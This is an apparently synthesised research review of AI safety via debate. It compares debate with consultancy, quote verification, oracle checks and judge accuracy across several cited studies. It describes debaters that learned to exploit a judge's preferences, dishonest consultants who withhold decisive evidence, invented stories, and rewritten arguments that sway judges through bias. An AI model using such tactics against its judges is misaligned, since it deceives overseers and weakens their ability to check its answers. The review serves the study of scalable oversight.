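Michael and colleagues saw a similar pattern when skilled people replaced GPT-4. Accuracy rose from 78% to 84% in debate and fell from 80% to 74% in consultancy. Neither change is statistically significant on its own, and people differ from GPT-4 in more than persuasiveness.

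### Training debaters to win

Choosing the best of 16 drafts only selects among arguments the model would have written anyway. Training is a harder test because the debater may learn new arguments that exploit the judge's weaknesses.

Anthropic used reinforcement learning to train a debater based on Claude 2. The debater argued for each answer in turn, and received more reward the more strongly the judge preferred the answer it was defending. At the same time, Anthropic trained the judge to predict the correct answer from the two statements. It tested both on 500 questions held back from training.

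| Training steps | Judge who reads the debate | Judge who sees only question and answers |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 73.1% | 67.2% |
| 25 | 74.7% | 66.0% |
| 50 | 77.7% | 67.0% |

The judge in the right-hand column trained on the same questions and did not improve, so the judge of debates must have become better at using the arguments, not just at guessing answers. The benefit of reading the debate grew from about 6 points to about 11. Accuracy in the right-hand column starts well above chance, perhaps because some questions were not about fiction. One published transcript concerns a magazine article on whether a president could get away with an affair, a topic on which general knowledge helps somewhat.

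There was no consultancy condition, so the table doesn't show what the opposing argument contributed. Anthropic also found no strong relationship between a debater's Elo rating and the judge's accuracy. In early runs, where the judge did not train, the debater learned to begin its case for the wrong answer by granting that the correct one looked right at first glance, because the judge favored arguments that started this way. Training the judge alongside the debater stopped this.

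Arnesen and colleagues found that training debaters to win made a fixed judge more accurate. They trained a small open model, Llama 3 8B, on two-round debates in which the judge saw only the parts of the story that the debaters quoted. At each turn the model wrote two alternative speeches, the judge scored the debates that followed from each, and training made the higher-scoring speech more likely. The judge was a version of GPT-4-Turbo that the researchers had fine-tuned on human judges' verdicts, partly because the original agreed with consultants 72% of the time. On 433 HARD questions, the judge was four points more accurate with the fully trained debater than with the initial one, although training did not reward the debater for being right. Training consultants the same way made them more convincing but did not make the judge more accurate.

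They also added two versions of consultancy that fall between the usual one and debate, so that debate's accuracy lead over ordinary consultancy can be split into parts. The accuracies are averages over all stages of training.

| Protocol | What the judge reads | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Single consultancy | Speeches for one answer | 68% |
| Ensembled consultancy | Speeches for each answer separately, with the two scores averaged | 72% |
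| Double consultancy | Speeches for both answers side by side, written without sight of each other | 75% |
| Debate | Speeches for both answers side by side, with the second round written in reply | 77% |

Debate leads single consultancy by nine points, and seven of those appear before either expert has read anything the other wrote. Most of the benefit came from letting the judge compare arguments for each answer, backed by evidence. Parrish and colleagues' judges already had both sides' snippets before they saw any arguments, which may be another reason the arguments added nothing.

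The remaining two points could come from the replies or from the training, since double consultancy used models that had trained as lone consultants. A further experiment suggests that training is the more likely source. Arnesen and colleagues ran one-round debates, which have no replies, and judges were as accurate as they were after two rounds. A one-round debate gives the judge the same format as a one-round double consultancy, yet in the second half of training, judges were more accurate with the models that had trained as debaters.

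By the end of training, the debater's speeches contained 96% more quoted words than at the start. The consultant's contained 70% fewer, although that estimate is very noisy, and nearly everything it quoted in its second speech repeated the first. Arnesen and colleagues suggest that training against an opponent discourages bare assertions because they look worse next to a well-supported argument. The consultant seems to have learned habits that worked on one particular judge. When an untrained GPT-4o judged the same models, its preferences among the debaters correlated almost perfectly with the original judge's (0.98), but its preferences among the consultants correlated much less closely (0.51).

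Rebuttals may have made so little difference because an 8-billion-parameter model writes poor ones, or because the judge couldn't make use of them. The model's size can't be the whole explanation, since Khan and colleagues found that additional rounds did not make model judges more accurate even when GPT-4-Turbo was debating. Rebuttals may matter more when skilled people debate. Michael and colleagues' judges chose the wrong answer in roughly 24 human debates, and they had ended about six of those after the opening statements, before either debater could reply.

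## What happens when quotations are taken away?

Khan and colleagues ran the most direct test of how quotations affect a judge. They kept GPT-4-Turbo as both expert and judge, and still selected the most persuasive of 16 drafts for each argument. Experts could only quote the story in one version, could only argue in their own words in another, and did both in the usual version. The researchers ran all three versions as debates and as consultancies.

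Under both protocols, the judge was least accurate with arguments alone and most accurate with quotations alone. Khan and colleagues published the accuracies as a chart. In the text, they give the order but not the values, and they describe accuracy with quotations alone as "much higher" than with arguments and quotations together.

| Version | Experts' own words | Quotations | Verification labels | Judge accuracy |
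|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quotations only | No | Yes | Yes | Highest |
| Quotations and arguments | Yes | Yes | Yes | Middle |
| Arguments only | Yes | No | No | Lowest |
| Quotations and arguments without labels | Yes | Yes | No | Not tested |

An expert who can't quote can still describe what happens in the story, so the judge in the arguments-only version gets some evidence. But that evidence is secondhand and comes from experts whose goal is to win.

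### How a false story wins

Khan and colleagues' explanation is that experts defending the wrong answer can lie more easily when they don't have to quote. In the earlier airlock example, a debater could claim that the captain accuses Orla in front of the whole crew. The honest debater could reply that no such scene exists, but the judge couldn't tell who was right. A debater who has to quote needs actual words from the story that seem to blame Orla, and there may not be any.

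The researchers therefore say that their main results hold only where debaters can give the judge verified evidence. They expect useful forms of debate to rely on such evidence in other fields too. Debaters might quote trusted sources, run simulations for a mathematical argument or cite experimental data in physics. The researchers also foresee a problem with knowledge a model absorbed in training, because the model may have no source to cite for it and no tool may be able to confirm it.

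This limit is a judgment about how far the results generalise, and the ablation only partly supports it. If a judge had no way to detect an invented story, its accuracy with arguments alone should fall to about the level of guessing. Khan and colleagues report that it fell, which is a weaker result. An invented story can contradict itself under questioning, and the models may also have been reluctant to lie. The researchers note that training had given their models a propensity for honesty, and that debate might not work with deceptive models. Without quotations, a model more willing to invent scenes could lower the judge's accuracy further than these debaters did.

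The ablation also compares quotations alone with quotations plus arguments, which shows the effect of adding prose. Khan and colleagues conclude that free prose makes experts with the wrong answer more persuasive. Both versions included the verification labels, so verification didn't stop the prose from misleading the judge. The researchers kept prose in their main experiments because people find it more natural to read and it is closer to how people use language models.

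The improvement in consultancy after the prose was removed probably came from the judge rejecting more of the incorrect consultants. If the judge agreed with 90% of consultants in the main experiment, roughly the rate Arnesen and colleagues reported, its 54% accuracy there means it believed 94% of correct consultants and 86% of incorrect ones. Believing every correct consultant would have added only three points to its accuracy, so if removing the prose added more than that, the judge must have rejected more of the incorrect ones.

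Parrish and colleagues saw a similar pattern in their single-turn experiment with people, where snippets raised accuracy and arguments added nothing further. In a follow-up survey of 91 of the workers, those who said they read the snippets were significantly more accurate than those who said they didn't. Reading the arguments made no significant difference. If the snippet result arose only because careful workers read more and answer more accurately, the same pattern should have appeared for arguments. A quarter of the workers said they mistrusted the arguments, but mistrust wasn't associated with better or worse performance.

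### Two changes at once

Khan and colleagues describe the ablation as a test of the quote verification system, but the arguments-only version removes the quotations along with their labels. To separate the two, the experiment would need the version in the last row of the table, in which debaters quote and nobody tells the judge which quotations are genuine. The drop in accuracy could then be split into two parts:

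labelled quotes − arguments only = (labelled quotes − unlabelled quotes) + (unlabelled quotes − arguments only)

The drop in accuracy when quotations are removed is the gain from verification plus whatever quotations contribute without it. Suppose that a judge scores 76% with labelled quotes and 66% with arguments only. If it scored 72% with unlabelled quotes, verification would account for four of the ten points. But the judge might score only 60% with unlabelled quotes, because an invented quotation can be more convincing than a bare assertion. Verification would then add 16 points, more than the whole drop, and unverified quotations would lower accuracy by six. The order of the three published results is compatible with either case.

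In another test, Khan and colleagues removed the verification tags from finished debates, which comes close to testing debate without quote verification. But the debaters had written those debates expecting their quotations to be checked, and the model that chose among their drafts had seen the tags. The stricter judge prompt also tells the judge to distrust any untagged quotation, so removing the tags makes every genuine quotation look suspect. A fair test would tell the debaters that nobody checks quotations, hide the tags from the model that chooses among drafts, and drop the judge's instruction to distrust untagged quotations.

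The selection step could also widen the difference between the versions. Drafts with failed quotes tend to lose when quotations are labelled, but when drafts contain only arguments, the selecting model picks the most convincing one whether or not its story is true. An expert defending the wrong answer therefore gets 16 attempts to invent a plausible story.

Length is another possible confound. In a tournament on 291 questions, Khan and colleagues asked debaters for arguments of 100, 200 or 300 words and found that GPT-4-Turbo rated longer arguments higher. They therefore normally keep each debater's argument between 70 and 150 words, but they don't specify whether the same limits applied to every version in the ablation. If they did, an expert who only quotes could fill all the space with text from the story, while an expert who also argues has to use some of it for commentary. The judge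 would then see more of the story in the quotations-only version, and the higher accuracy there could come partly from the additional evidence. If the limits did not apply, the versions may have differed in length as well as content.

A list of passages also gives a judge fewer cues about which expert sounds confident or reasonable. This may partly explain why removing prose helps, but it makes it harder to tell whether the judge benefits from getting more evidence or from losing persuasive language.

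### The drop in consultancy

When Khan and colleagues removed the quotations, accuracy also fell in consultancy, where the judge hears only one expert. At least part of the benefit of quotations therefore doesn't depend on having an opponent. Debate's lead over consultancy depends on quotations only if removing them lowered accuracy more in debate than in consultancy.

Even exact values would be hard to interpret with this judge. Based on its scores in the main experiment, accuracy can fall by 26 points in debate before it reaches 50%, but by only four in consultancy. Consultancy accuracy would fall below 50% only if false consultants became more convincing than honest ones. A larger drop in debate would therefore be weak evidence that debate depends on quotations more than consultancy does. Human judges would provide a better test because they scored 78% in consultancy with the same model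 arguing.

Michael and colleagues offer some indirect evidence. GPT-4 quoted far less than people did, and debate had no advantage over consultancy when GPT-4 was arguing. They suggest that its poor use of evidence is one reason, and an opponent who rarely produces useful passages does seem likely to help a judge less. But judges were also more accurate with GPT-4 consultants than with human ones, which is the opposite of what happened in the ablation. The comparison can't show what quotations contribute on their own, because GPT-4 and the human experts differed in skill as well as in how much they quoted.

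### What human judges say they rely on

Khan and colleagues did not repeat the ablation with human judges. The nearest evidence is their survey, in which 13 of the 16 human judges who replied (81%) said they relied mostly on quotes. Even if all five judges who didn't reply relied on something else, those 13 would still be a majority of the 21.

The researchers ran the survey during their pilot experiments, just after a batch of questions that contained only debates, so the answers may describe how people judge debates better than how they judge consultancies. Three-quarters of respondents found debates easier to judge, and none said they usually decided after the first round. Most of these judges therefore seem to have relied on quotations without settling on an answer as soon as they saw the first few.

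People can be wrong about what influences them, and a judge who relies mostly on quotes may still accept the debater's explanation of what a quote means. Judges also always saw the verification labels, so the survey can't show whether they would have given quotations as much weight without the labels. They might have become suspicious of all quotations, or they might have kept trusting them and been easier to fool. Those reactions would affect accuracy differently, and GPT-4-Turbo's behaviour is a poor guide to which is more likely, since that model had to be told repeatedly to take the labels seriously.

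### Removing only the labels

No large debate experiment appears to have varied whether quotations were verified while still letting debaters quote. The closest is *Are LLMs really that gullible?*, a small, undated GitHub project by the user AlmightyPeanut. It used GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, as debaters and judge on 100 QuALITY questions. In one condition, a program checked the quotations, and the debaters knew this. In the other, the quotations weren't checked, but the debaters were still encouraged to quote. The judge decided each debate twice, with the order of the answers reversed the second time.

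| Position of the correct answer | Correct verdicts with the check | Correct verdicts without the check |
|---|---|---|
| First | 78 of 100 | 75 of 100 |
| Second | 34 of 100 | 40 of 100 |
| Both | 112 of 200 | 115 of 200 |

The check made no visible difference to accuracy, but the experiment could easily have missed one. With the check, 37 verdicts changed from right to wrong and 34 changed from wrong to right. That is a change of −1.5 points, with a 95% margin of error of about eight points if the 200 pairs of verdicts are treated as independent. A gain of six points from verification would be consistent with these results.

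A bigger problem is that the judge usually picked whichever answer came first, in 72% of cases with the check and about 68% without it. Its overall accuracy was about 57%, so it got little out of the debates in either condition, and labels can't help a judge that mostly responds to answer order. AlmightyPeanut suggests that weaker models may be unable to use verification, which is plausible but would need a test with a stronger judge. The project also had no consultancy condition, so it can't measure how much debate depends on the check.

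A better test would also need to report how many quotations fail verification. Accurate labels can expose invented quotations when debaters produce them often. If nearly all quotations are genuine, labels can still reassure a judge who would otherwise doubt them, but they would add almost nothing for a judge who already trusts quotations. An experiment with honest debaters could therefore show no benefit from a check that would matter a great deal with dishonest ones.

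More recent systems have adopted the check without measuring its value. In *Beyond Risk Cues*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) built ScamCourt, in which two models argue over whether a video is a scam and a third decides. A program checks the debaters' quotations against the video's title, description and transcript, and confirms that any frame they cite exists. Wang, Li and colleagues tested the system without debate at judging time and without debate training, but not without the citation check. The judge also sees the video frames and text, so removing the check might make less difference than in a debate about a story the judge can't see.

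Some evidence about judges who can't detect fabrication comes from outside debate. *Copies Are Not Confirmations* (2026) tested whether four language models would accept claims about invented people, about whom they could know nothing. With no supporting report, the models accepted at most 1% of the false claims. Llama 3.2, a small open model, accepted 6% with one report and 71% with three reprints of it. Phi4, a larger open model, accepted 21% and 90%. The models accepted true and false claims at nearly the same rates, so the reports persuaded them without helping them tell which claims were true.

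Those models had no opponent to challenge the reports, which came from the experimenters rather than a debater. The experiment therefore doesn't show how often a debate judge would believe an invented quotation. It suggests that a debater might gain by repeating one, at least when the judge knows nothing else about the story.

What the judge can compare a fabrication with also affects how convincing it is. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* contrasts program code with ARC, a set of visual puzzles with worked examples. A made-up rule for an ARC puzzle is hard to pass off as real because it has to fit several examples the judge can see, but a made-up account of what a program does at each step is much easier to believe if nobody runs the program.

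## When does evidence that passes a check lead judges to the wrong answer?

A judge can reach the wrong answer even when every quotation is genuine, because the expert who chose the quotations may have left out the passage that matters. In the main human experiment by Khan and colleagues, judges gave 161 wrong verdicts, in 22% of consultancies and 12% of debates. For each one, the researchers read the transcript, the judge's explanation and the relevant parts of the story, and recorded what had gone wrong. Michael and colleagues did the same for their human-only sessions, which produced roughly 25 wrong verdicts under each protocol.

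| Cause, as a share of wrong verdicts | Khan, consultancy | Khan, debate | Michael, consultancy | Michael, debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge could not get key evidence from a consultant with the wrong answer | 74% | – | 52% | – |
| Expert with the correct answer used evidence poorly | 13% | 67% | 20% | 46% |
| Judge missed evidence or a clear argument | 11% | 25% | 20% | 38% |
| Debater with the correct answer did not respond adequately to the opponent | – | 26% | 0% | 21% |

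One wrong verdict can have several causes. Debates also produced fewer wrong verdicts than consultancies, so the percentages here are shares of all debates or consultancies, not just those judged wrongly. Evidence that the judge failed to obtain contributed to errors in about 16% of Khan and colleagues' consultancies and 14% of Michael and colleagues'. Only a consultant arguing for the wrong answer has such evidence to withhold, and about half the consultants were assigned the wrong answer. In the larger experiment, withheld evidence therefore contributed to errors in roughly a third of the consultancies where the consultant argued for the wrong answer. Poor use of evidence by the correct side contributed to errors in about 8% of Khan and colleagues' debates and 7% of Michael and colleagues'.

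### How an opponent repairs an omission

Khan and colleagues describe consultants who quoted passages that seemed to support the wrong answer and avoided the ones that would have refuted it. Judges who asked for contrary evidence often got none, and they had no good way to tell whether the consultant was hiding a passage or no such passage existed.

A small calculation shows how little the judge learns. Suppose that a contrary passage exists only when the consultant is wrong, and that the judge fails to see it with probability h. The judge starts with even odds. If no contrary passage appears, then

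chance that the consultant is right = 1 / (1 + h)

If wrong consultants hide the passage 90% of the time, its absence raises the judge's confidence only from 50% to 53%. If there is also an opponent who has a reason to quote the passage and an 80% chance of finding and quoting it, the probability h that the passage stays hidden when the consultant is wrong is at most 0.2. Its absence then raises the judge's confidence to at least 83%.

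A matching program can't find a decisive passage that the experts left out, because it checks only the quotations they submit. Even if it also printed the surrounding sentences, it would miss a passage twenty pages away. Somebody has to read the whole story with the question in mind and want to find that passage. Supplying it is a clear case of giving judges information they lack, and Carro and colleagues suggest that debate may help most when it does this, rather than when it has to change a belief judges already hold.

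Seeing more genuine text does not always make a judge more accurate. Human consultants in Michael and colleagues' experiment revealed more of the story than human debaters did, yet their judges were less accurate. Persistent questioning can help somewhat. In some of those consultancies, a careful judge drew out the right evidence. When Khan and colleagues used model judges and varied consultancy from one to six rounds, accuracy rose with more rounds because consultants arguing for the wrong answer became less persuasive. They suspect that asking more questions made the judge less inclined to go along with the consultant.

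The honest debater also has to find the right quotations. In many of the debates that Khan and colleagues' judges got wrong, the story contained a quotation that clearly established the correct answer or disproved a claim by the other side, but the honest debater didn't use it. Some debaters spent later rounds repeating quotations they had already given. In 26% of the wrong debate verdicts, the correct answer was hard to demonstrate with any quotations, so choosing them better may not help.

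Michael and colleagues argue that as experts improve, one of these kinds of error should become rarer and the other more common. Honest debaters would miss less evidence, while dishonest consultants would hide it better, especially if the source were much longer than a short story. This is plausible, but the researchers acknowledge that dishonest debaters would improve too.

The error analyses can't establish what caused the wrong verdicts, because the researchers knew which verdicts were wrong before they looked for causes. Someone who has a long story and knows the correct answer can nearly always find a quotation that the honest debater should have used. A fairer comparison would also count how often the honest debater missed equally good evidence in debates that ended in correct verdicts.

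### Genuine evidence on both sides

Once an opponent has supplied the missing passage, the judge has to weigh it against the other evidence. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) tested whether the style of an argument can affect how judges do this. They used language models to write debates about four detective stories, with one side accusing the real culprit and the other an innocent suspect. Both sides could interpret the evidence as they liked but were instructed not to invent facts.

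The researchers then rewrote one side's arguments to exploit a known weakness in human judgment. Some versions relied on the weight people give to early information, and others used logical fallacies, professional-sounding jargon or extra length. Each of 369 participants judged one debate, and the rewriting moved verdicts towards the manipulated side by 8.6 percentage points (95% interval 2.9 to 14.2). The estimates for the four techniques ranged from 7.1 to 11.1 points, but none was statistically significant on its own.

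The 8.6 points measure how far presentation can move a verdict when the facts stay the same. They are not a loss of accuracy, because the researchers manipulated the correct side as often as the wrong one. The effect is probably larger than it would be in an ordinary debate, for two reasons. The researchers kept a manipulated debate only if it had swayed at least one of six model judges and had moved none the other way. They also left the other side's speeches unchanged, so the opponent could not object to a fallacy or explain the jargon.

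Model judges also have trouble with mixed evidence. In *Cherry-pick Override*, Xu (2026) gave language models claims for which a fact-checking dataset lists evidence on both sides, and let them answer that the evidence conflicts. A panel of three models still declared 18.7% of 150 such claims supported or refuted. Four newer models, judging individually, did so for 21.3% to 48.0%. For the claim that face masks cause hypoxia, the record contained a general refutation for healthy people and a qualification about prolonged N-95 use by people with lung disease. The panel answered that the evidence refutes the claim, with a mean confidence of 96%.

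Xu then asked two of the models, in a fresh conversation, whether the evidence was two-sided. They recognized the conflict in about two-thirds of the cases where they had previously ignored it. A debate judge has to pick a side, so choosing one is not an error, but a model judge's confident verdict evidently doesn't reliably show that the evidence all points one way. Xu's rates depend on the dataset's labels, which nobody has independently confirmed for this class of claims.

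### A judge with a few questions to an oracle

In a 2026 experiment with debates about three fictional worlds, a few checks made judges less accurate, even though the judges chose what to check. Letting judges choose is an obvious remedy if the problem is selection by interested experts.

Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a page-long description of each world's politics, history and unresolved problems. It also wrote 106 questions that required combining several facts, such as whether a blockade had strengthened or weakened one state's economy relative to a rival's. Every question came with a correct answer and a plausible wrong one. Two copies of Llama 3.3 70B, an open model, read the description and debated the answers to each question three times, producing 318 debates of three rounds each.

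The judge was either the same 70-billion-parameter model or an 8-billion-parameter one. It read the debate but not the description. Before deciding, it could put a limited number of questions to an oracle, another copy of the 70B model with access to the description. Each question was about whether the text supported a particular assertion, and the oracle answered "yes", "no" or "not addressed".

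| Questions allowed | Wrong side wins, 70B judge | Wrong side wins, 8B judge |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.9% | 18.6% |
| 1 | 8.8% | 21.4% |
| 2 | 9.4% | 26.1% |
| 5 | 5.3% | 23.0% |
| 20 (39 debates) | 0.0% | Not tested |

The gain from the check was negative for both judges at every budget from one to five questions. The experimenter read the debates that a judge had decided correctly without the oracle but incorrectly with it, and found two causes for the errors.

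One source of error was that the oracle denied claims that were true or nearly true. For example, a judge asked whether the text stated that a government had paid a penalty of 200 units of iron "without dispute". The text reported the payment but did not mention whether anyone disputed it, so the oracle should have answered "not addressed". It answered "no" instead, which undermined the honest debater. False denials accounted for about 60% of the 70B judge's new errors.

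The other cause was true but irrelevant claims. A judge would ask the oracle about an accurate statement by the dishonest debater, get a correct "yes", and take this as support for the debater's conclusion, even though the statement didn't decide the question. About 80% of the 8B judge's new errors happened this way.

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* documents a similar mistake with ARC, the visual puzzles mentioned earlier. A model proposes a rule, and the judge decides whether the proposed solution is correct. The paper's reviewers found that in 89% to 100% of the cases where judges wrongly accepted a solution, the judge had tested the rule on the proposer's worked examples but not on the held-out grid. A wrong rule can fit every worked example and still fail on the held-out grid.

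The oracle's mistakes are also unsurprising for a language model. *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise* (2026) gave ten model judges identical evidence and compared their verdicts with the reference labels of three fact-checking datasets. Accuracy ranged from 72% to 85% on the easiest dataset and from 48% to 72% on the hardest. Every judge sometimes declined to decide a claim that was settled according to the reference label. An oracle that answers questions about meaning can check much more than a string search can, but unlike a string search, it can misread the text, and the judge may not notice the error.

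### Why was the judge right 98% of the time without checking anything?

The 70B judge knew nothing about the fictional worlds and had no verified evidence, but it chose the wrong side in only six of 318 debates (about 2%). In Khan and colleagues' experiments, GPT-4-Turbo judged debates with verified quotes and was wrong about 24% of the time. The fictional-world debates must have been much easier to judge.

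Weak arguments for the wrong answer are a likely reason. In the one exchange that the experimenter printed, the debater defending the wrong answer accepts that the state's new iron output overtook its old bronze output and that the state's rival lost revenue, and disputes only how much these facts matter. A judge who knows nothing about the fictional world can rely on facts that both sides accept. Khan and colleagues guarded against such concessions by adjusting the prompts and using tempting wrong answers, and they picked the best of 16 drafts. The fictional-world experiment used a wrong answer written by a model and didn't choose among drafts of each debater's argument.

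The answers may also have hinted at which one was correct. In the printed example, the correct answer cites a date and a percentage, while the wrong one cites no figures. Testing a naive judge could have shown whether the questions were guessable, but the experimenter didn't do this.

Whatever the reason, a judge who is nearly always right has little to gain from a check. Let e be the error rate without checks, f the share of wrong verdicts that checking corrects, and r the share of right verdicts that it spoils. Then

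error rate with checks = e(1 − f) + (1 − e)r

The 70B judge's initial error rate, e, is 1.9%. If the oracle's answers had corrected all six wrong verdicts but reversed more than six of the 312 right ones (1.9%), accuracy would still have fallen. For a judge with a 24% initial error rate, checks that corrected every wrong verdict could reverse up to 32% of the right ones before accuracy fell. The same imperfect oracle might therefore help in harder debates. But the 8B judge started with an 18.6% error rate and still got worse, so high initial accuracy can't be the whole explanation.

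Extra information would not lower an ideal judge's accuracy on average, because the judge could always ignore it. Without the oracle, the 70B judge's verdicts were right 52 times as often as they were wrong. An answer from the oracle should therefore overturn a typical verdict only if that answer is more than 52 times as likely when the verdict is wrong as when it is right. A "no" from an oracle that sometimes denies true claims is far less informative than that. The judge seems to have greatly overestimated either the oracle's reliability or the relevance of its answers.

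Harm to the 70B judge is fairly well supported statistically, but harm to the 8B judge is less certain. The three debates about each question share the same facts and the same wrong answer, so they are not independent tests. In the worst case, the 318 debates would carry only as much information as 106 independent ones. On that assumption, the 70B judge's 6.9-point rise in error rate with a budget of one question has a margin of error of about six points, while the 8B judge's largest rise, 7.5 points, has a margin of about 11. Both margins would probably be narrower if they accounted for each judge seeing the same debates at every budget.

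The judge's perfect score with 20 oracle questions is only weak evidence that 20 questions are better than none. At the 1.9% error rate it had without the oracle, the judge would have made no mistakes in 39 independent debates nearly half the time. The experiment also had no consultancy condition, so it can't show whether an oracle would have a larger effect, good or bad, on a judge who hears only one side.

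### When a few checks are enough

*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* works out when a person who can make only a limited number of checks is justified in accepting a claim. It considers one expert, as in consultancy, and requires four things:

- There is a known limit, q, on the chance that a false claim passes a correctly performed check, however the expert responds.
- The person performs each check correctly with probability at least c.
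- If the claim is true, an honest expert supplies what the check needs with probability at least a.
- The person has time for enough checks to reach a standard of evidence fixed in advance.

The person rejects the claim as soon as one check fails. Allowing for human mistakes, the chance that a false claim passes a single check is at most

p = 1 − c(1 − q)

If these limits hold in every round, regardless of the results of earlier rounds, a false claim passes all n checks with probability at most pⁿ, and a true claim passes them all with probability at least (ac)ⁿ. More checks therefore protect better against false claims but also give a true claim more chances to fail by accident.

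The paper's favorable example is a claim that C is the product of two large matrices, A and B. Instead of multiplying them, the person draws a random vector t of zeros and ones and compares A(Bt) with Ct. If C is wrong, the two results differ at least half the time, so q is 1/2. If people perform each check correctly about 99% of the time and the expert is equally reliable, five checks reduce the chance of accepting a false claim to about 3.3%. Four checks would leave it at 6.5%, above the paper's 5% target. With five checks, a true claim still has at least a 91% chance of passing.

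Its unfavorable example is a conference schedule with 100 requirements, such as that no speaker has two sessions at once. A false schedule may violate just one requirement, so a randomly chosen check has a 1% chance of testing the one it violates. If the organizer performs 90% of checks correctly, meeting the same 5% target takes 332 passed checks. Even a perfect schedule would then have almost no guaranteed chance of being accepted, because a single mistake by the organizer leads to rejection. The organizer may also follow up suspicious entries, provided that a fixed share of the checks remains random, but only the random checks have a guaranteed chance of catching an error. If one check in five is random, the number of passed checks needed rises to 1,663.

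The fictional-world experiment met none of the conditions that would have protected its judges. The judges chose questions by following the debate, with no random component, and nobody had measured how often the oracle was wrong. The debated questions also differed more fundamentally from the schedule example, where a single unmet requirement refutes the claim that the schedule is conflict-free. Whether a blockade strengthened an economy depends on how several true facts weigh against one another, and confirming one of them has no known bearing on the answer.

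Quote verification can mislead a judge who treats it as a test of the debater's answer. Wrong answers usually have genuine quotations to support them too, so even a long run of verified quotations may be almost no evidence that the answer is correct.

The paper did not test whether human reviewers can carry out its checks reliably. In its simulations, one model questioned another without any prescribed checks or threshold. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult questions, an answer's surviving this questioning did not indicate that it was correct. Claude Haiku 4.5 accepted 32% of Claude Sonnet 4.6's wrong initial answers without revision, but only 25% of its correct ones.

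An opponent could greatly reduce the amount of checking needed. Suppose an opponent finds a conflict in a faulty schedule 95% of the time and tells the organizer where to look. If each check is still 90% reliable, one check would catch a faulty schedule about 86% of the time, compared with 0.9% for a random check. The opponent plays the same part as Bob in the prime-counting example. But the 86% rate depends on the opponent's skill, whereas the guarantee for random checks holds whatever the expert does. Honest debaters who overlooked the best quotation contributed to two-thirds of the wrong debate verdicts in Khan and colleagues' experiment, so a 95% success rate cannot be assumed.

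## Does debate help when no evidence check is available?

Debate can beat consultancy even when nobody verifies the evidence. Kenton and colleagues found this with model judges on questions where nothing was hidden from the judge, and Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, found it with people judging claims about COVID-19. These results measure debate's lead without a check, which is one half of the dependence formula. They don't measure the lead with a check for the same judges and questions, so that lead might still be larger. Much of debate's lead also comes from how experimenters set up consultancy, where half the consultants have to defend a wrong answer.

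### Nine tasks, with and without a hidden text

Kenton and colleagues ran both kinds of task in one study. They built nine tasks from eight datasets, using GPQA twice. They gave every question two possible answers and sampled 128 questions for each task.

| Task | Questions | Hidden from the judge | Passage check |
|---|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | About short stories | The story | Yes |
| BoolQ | Yes-or-no questions about Wikipedia articles | The article | Yes |
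| GPQA-extractive | Very hard biology, chemistry and physics | An expert's explanation of the answer | Yes |
| GPQA | The same science questions | Nothing | No |
| MMLU | School and college subjects | Nothing | No |
| TruthfulQA | Questions that tempt models to repeat common falsehoods | Nothing | No |
| PrOntoQA | Logic puzzles with made-up premises | Nothing | No |
| GSM8KQA | Grade-school maths, answered with short programs | Nothing | No |
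| MMMU | College-level questions with images | Nothing | No |

Google's Gemini Pro 1.5 played the debaters and the consultant, and each debate or consultation lasted three rounds. The judges were Gemini Pro 1.5 and three weaker models: Gemini Pro 1.0, GPT-3.5 and Gemma 7B, a small open model. Only Gemini Pro 1.5 could judge the image questions. The judges also answered every question without help, and answered the hidden-text questions a second time with access to the full text.

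Kenton and colleagues show the accuracies in charts. Their text gives the direction of each difference and some p-values.

| Type of task | Debate against consultancy | Debate against direct answering |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden text, with passage check | Debate better | Debate better for three judges, no better for Gemma 7B; all four did best with the full text |
| Nothing hidden, text only | Debate better | Debate better for GPT-3.5 (p = 0.037), no clear difference for Gemini Pro 1.0 (p = 0.1), worse for Gemma 7B and Gemini Pro 1.5 |
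| Nothing hidden, with images | Debate better | No clear difference (p = 0.11) |

So debate can outperform consultancy without a passage check. The image result is the least secure of the three, because the paper's main text calls it significant but its appendix lists this task as the exception to the low p-values.

When the judge can see everything the debaters see, direct answering is harder to beat, because the judge may already know the answer or be able to work it out. Gemma 7B and Gemini Pro 1.5 did better alone than with a debate, and worst with consultancy, so for these judges debate only did less harm than consultancy. A consultant arguing for a wrong answer can persuade a judge to abandon a correct one.

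Kenton and colleagues think that Gemma 7B was too weak to learn much from the arguments and that Gemini Pro 1.5 had no disadvantage to overcome, since it was judging copies of itself. That leaves GPT-3.5 and Gemini Pro 1.0 as the best stand-ins for a weak supervisor, and debate helped them only slightly or not at all. The researchers suspect that developers tune models to answer questions rather than judge debates, so some training as a judge might help.

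The debaters' persuasiveness also mattered less when no text was hidden from the judge. On the hidden-text tasks, judge accuracy rose with the debaters' Elo ratings. On the text-only tasks with nothing hidden, the debaters differed less in their ratings and in how accurate they made the judge. A judge who can see the whole problem depends less on what the debaters tell it.

The researchers read 24 such debates that Gemini Pro 1.5 had judged incorrectly, 12 from PrOntoQA and 12 from TruthfulQA. In 11 of the PrOntoQA debates, the judge made a logical mistake, often after the honest debater had pointed out the flaw in the other side's argument. The judge had all the premises, so a program that checks logical steps could have caught these mistakes. In six of the TruthfulQA debates, the question was ambiguous and the dishonest debater chose a reading that suited its answer. Only one of the 24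 errors arose because the judge needed verified information from outside the debate.

### Why the two kinds of task don't isolate the check

Comparing debate's benefits on the two kinds of task doesn't isolate the effect of the passage check, because the tasks also differ in two other ways. Where debaters can quote passages that a program labels, the judge can't see a text it needs, and the questions are about different subjects. A judge who can't see the story starts close to guessing and has a lot to gain from anyone who has read it, whether or not a program checks the quotations.

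The two versions of GPQA come closer to a controlled comparison because they use the same questions. But in the version with a hidden text, the debaters receive an expert's explanation of the correct answer, so they know much more than in the other version. The debater with the wrong answer also has to find support in a text that explains why that answer is wrong. A clean test would give debaters the explanation in both versions, let them quote from it, and hide only the labels in one of them.

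In all nine tasks, debate also had its doubled word allowance, which may explain part of its lead with or without a passage check.

### Earlier failures without a hidden text

Khan and colleagues recommend using stories hidden from the judge partly because debate had failed in their own trials without them. In those trials, GPT-4 played both debaters and the judge on ten sets of questions, including MMLU. They also prompted a single model in several ways and compared its best score with debate's. Debate did worse on every set except TruthfulQA.

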